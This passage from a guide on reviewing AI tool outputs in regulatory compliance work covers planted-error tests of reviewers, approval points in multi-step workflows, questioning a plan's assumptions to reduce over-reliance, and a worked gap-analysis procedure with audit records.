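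*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method with 12 people who had teaching experience and were reviewing a model's scores for teaching videos. The researchers changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which gave them 26 usable errors. The reviewers knew that the model could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted. Their ratings of agreement with each score separated the planted errors from sound scores fairly well (AUROC 0.77). But the researchers kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video, so the result provides little evidence about mistakes that need outside knowledge to detect.

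Planted errors can easily be too obvious. Litvak abandoned a first set because the models caught every error, and made the next set harder to catch by deleting text. A compliance team should likewise delete an exemption from some outputs, as well as insert false article numbers. It must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before anyone uses the outputs. Staff should know that the team plants errors, since a secret test could damage their trust in their managers.

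Planting errors in the tool's output may also keep a reviewer alert, since she tends to catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. The extra errors would make her more suspicious, so she would also reject more correct answers. Her catch rate while planted errors are common may therefore be higher than in ordinary work.

Reviewers can learn from these tests only if someone tells them the results. Feedback seems to have helped people use confidence scores in the earlier experiments, but in compliance work the true answer may emerge years later or never, so the feedback has to come from planted errors and expert re-checks. Reviewers should also be told when they rejected a right answer, because if they hear only about the errors they missed, they may start rejecting too much.

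### Approval points in longer workflows

When a tool carries out several steps in a row, the firm can add approval points, where the tool stops until a person accepts the work so far. Stopping after every step is not always worthwhile. In the earlier four-step example, each step is right 90 percent of the time, and about 66 disclosures in 100 come out right. If a reviewer catches and corrects 80 percent of the errors at each step, that rises to about 92. A single review at the end would achieve the same result with a quarter as many checks if it caught and corrected 77 percent of the wrong outcomes.

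A reviewer who checks only at the end may catch far fewer errors than one who also checks earlier steps, because she has little chance of noticing from the final report that the tool left out a document at the start. The best points to pause for review are probably after a step that everything else depends on and before an action that is hard to undo.

An approval point also fails if people approve everything. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review a model's plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

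People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered changes to a step accepted it most often. The assumptions group differed significantly only from the changes group, and neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper's summary therefore overstates the result when it says the assumption questions reduced over-reliance. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to which questions made them less likely to accept flawed work.

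Asking about assumptions takes little effort and suits compliance work. For example, an officer can more easily judge a plan's assumption that the firm has no customers abroad than whether the whole plan is correct.

### A regulatory gap analysis from start to finish

In a gap analysis, a team compares its policies with every duty in a rule. The table combines the designs into one procedure and marks the basis for each step. "Partly tested" means the evidence is mixed or comes from other kinds of work.

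| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the tool | Runs each candidate on past comparisons that experts have marked, and records its errors by type of duty | Tested: benchmarks show that reliability varies by task |
| 2. Fix the sources | Lists the laws, versions and jurisdictions, and loads the full texts | Reasoning |
| 3. List the duties | Has an officer and the tool make separate lists, then approves a merged one | Partly tested: models often miss deletions |
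| 4. Compare | Has the tool quote the rule and the policy and choose "compliant", "gap" or "cannot tell", with a note on types of duty it often gets wrong | Partly tested: sources and failure descriptions |
| 5. Decide first on major duties | Has the officer record her own view before she sees the tool's | Partly tested: less over-reliance in one study, no benefit in others |
| 6. Check | Checks major duties, gaps and doubtful answers against the full text | Reasoning: the cost calculation |
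| 7. Test the checking | Re-checks a random sample, plants errors and gives reviewers the results | Partly tested: a simulation and a study of teaching videos |
| 8. Approve the report | Has a second person question its assumptions before anyone changes a policy | Partly tested: no significant gain over a control group |
| 9. Keep the record | Saves the sources, outputs, checks and reasons | Reasoning |

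Suppose the two lists in step 3 together give 46 duties. Four more are probably missing, and a further search finds two of them. The tool labels ten of the 48 duties as gaps and 38 as compliant. People usually discover a false "gap" when they try to fix the policy, but a false "compliant" gives them no reason to look again. The "compliant" labels therefore need more attention than the word suggests.

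The officer checks all ten gaps, since somebody has to plan the remedies anyway. She also checks the 12 "compliant" labels on major duties and six others with low confidence, and a colleague checks a random five of the remaining 20. That makes 33 checks and leaves 15 labels unchecked. Checking those too would cost only €600 at €40 each, so the team may as well check everything on a list this short. Routing becomes worthwhile when the firm has hundreds of policies or repeats the comparison every month.

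One analysis is also too small to show how good the reviewers are at catching errors. The team might plant four errors in it and combine the results with those from later analyses, as long as the tool and the type of task stay the same.

The audit record should let someone else repeat each check. It should include the version of every law and policy, the version of the tool and its model, the instructions the team gave it, and the original output with its confidence score. It should also include the officer's first answer, the passages she opened, her final decision and her reason for any change. Entries should be specific enough for an auditor to test, such as "Read the definitions chapter; the small-firm exemption does not apply because the firm belongs to a larger group", rather than "Reviewed and approved", which shows only that somebody signed.
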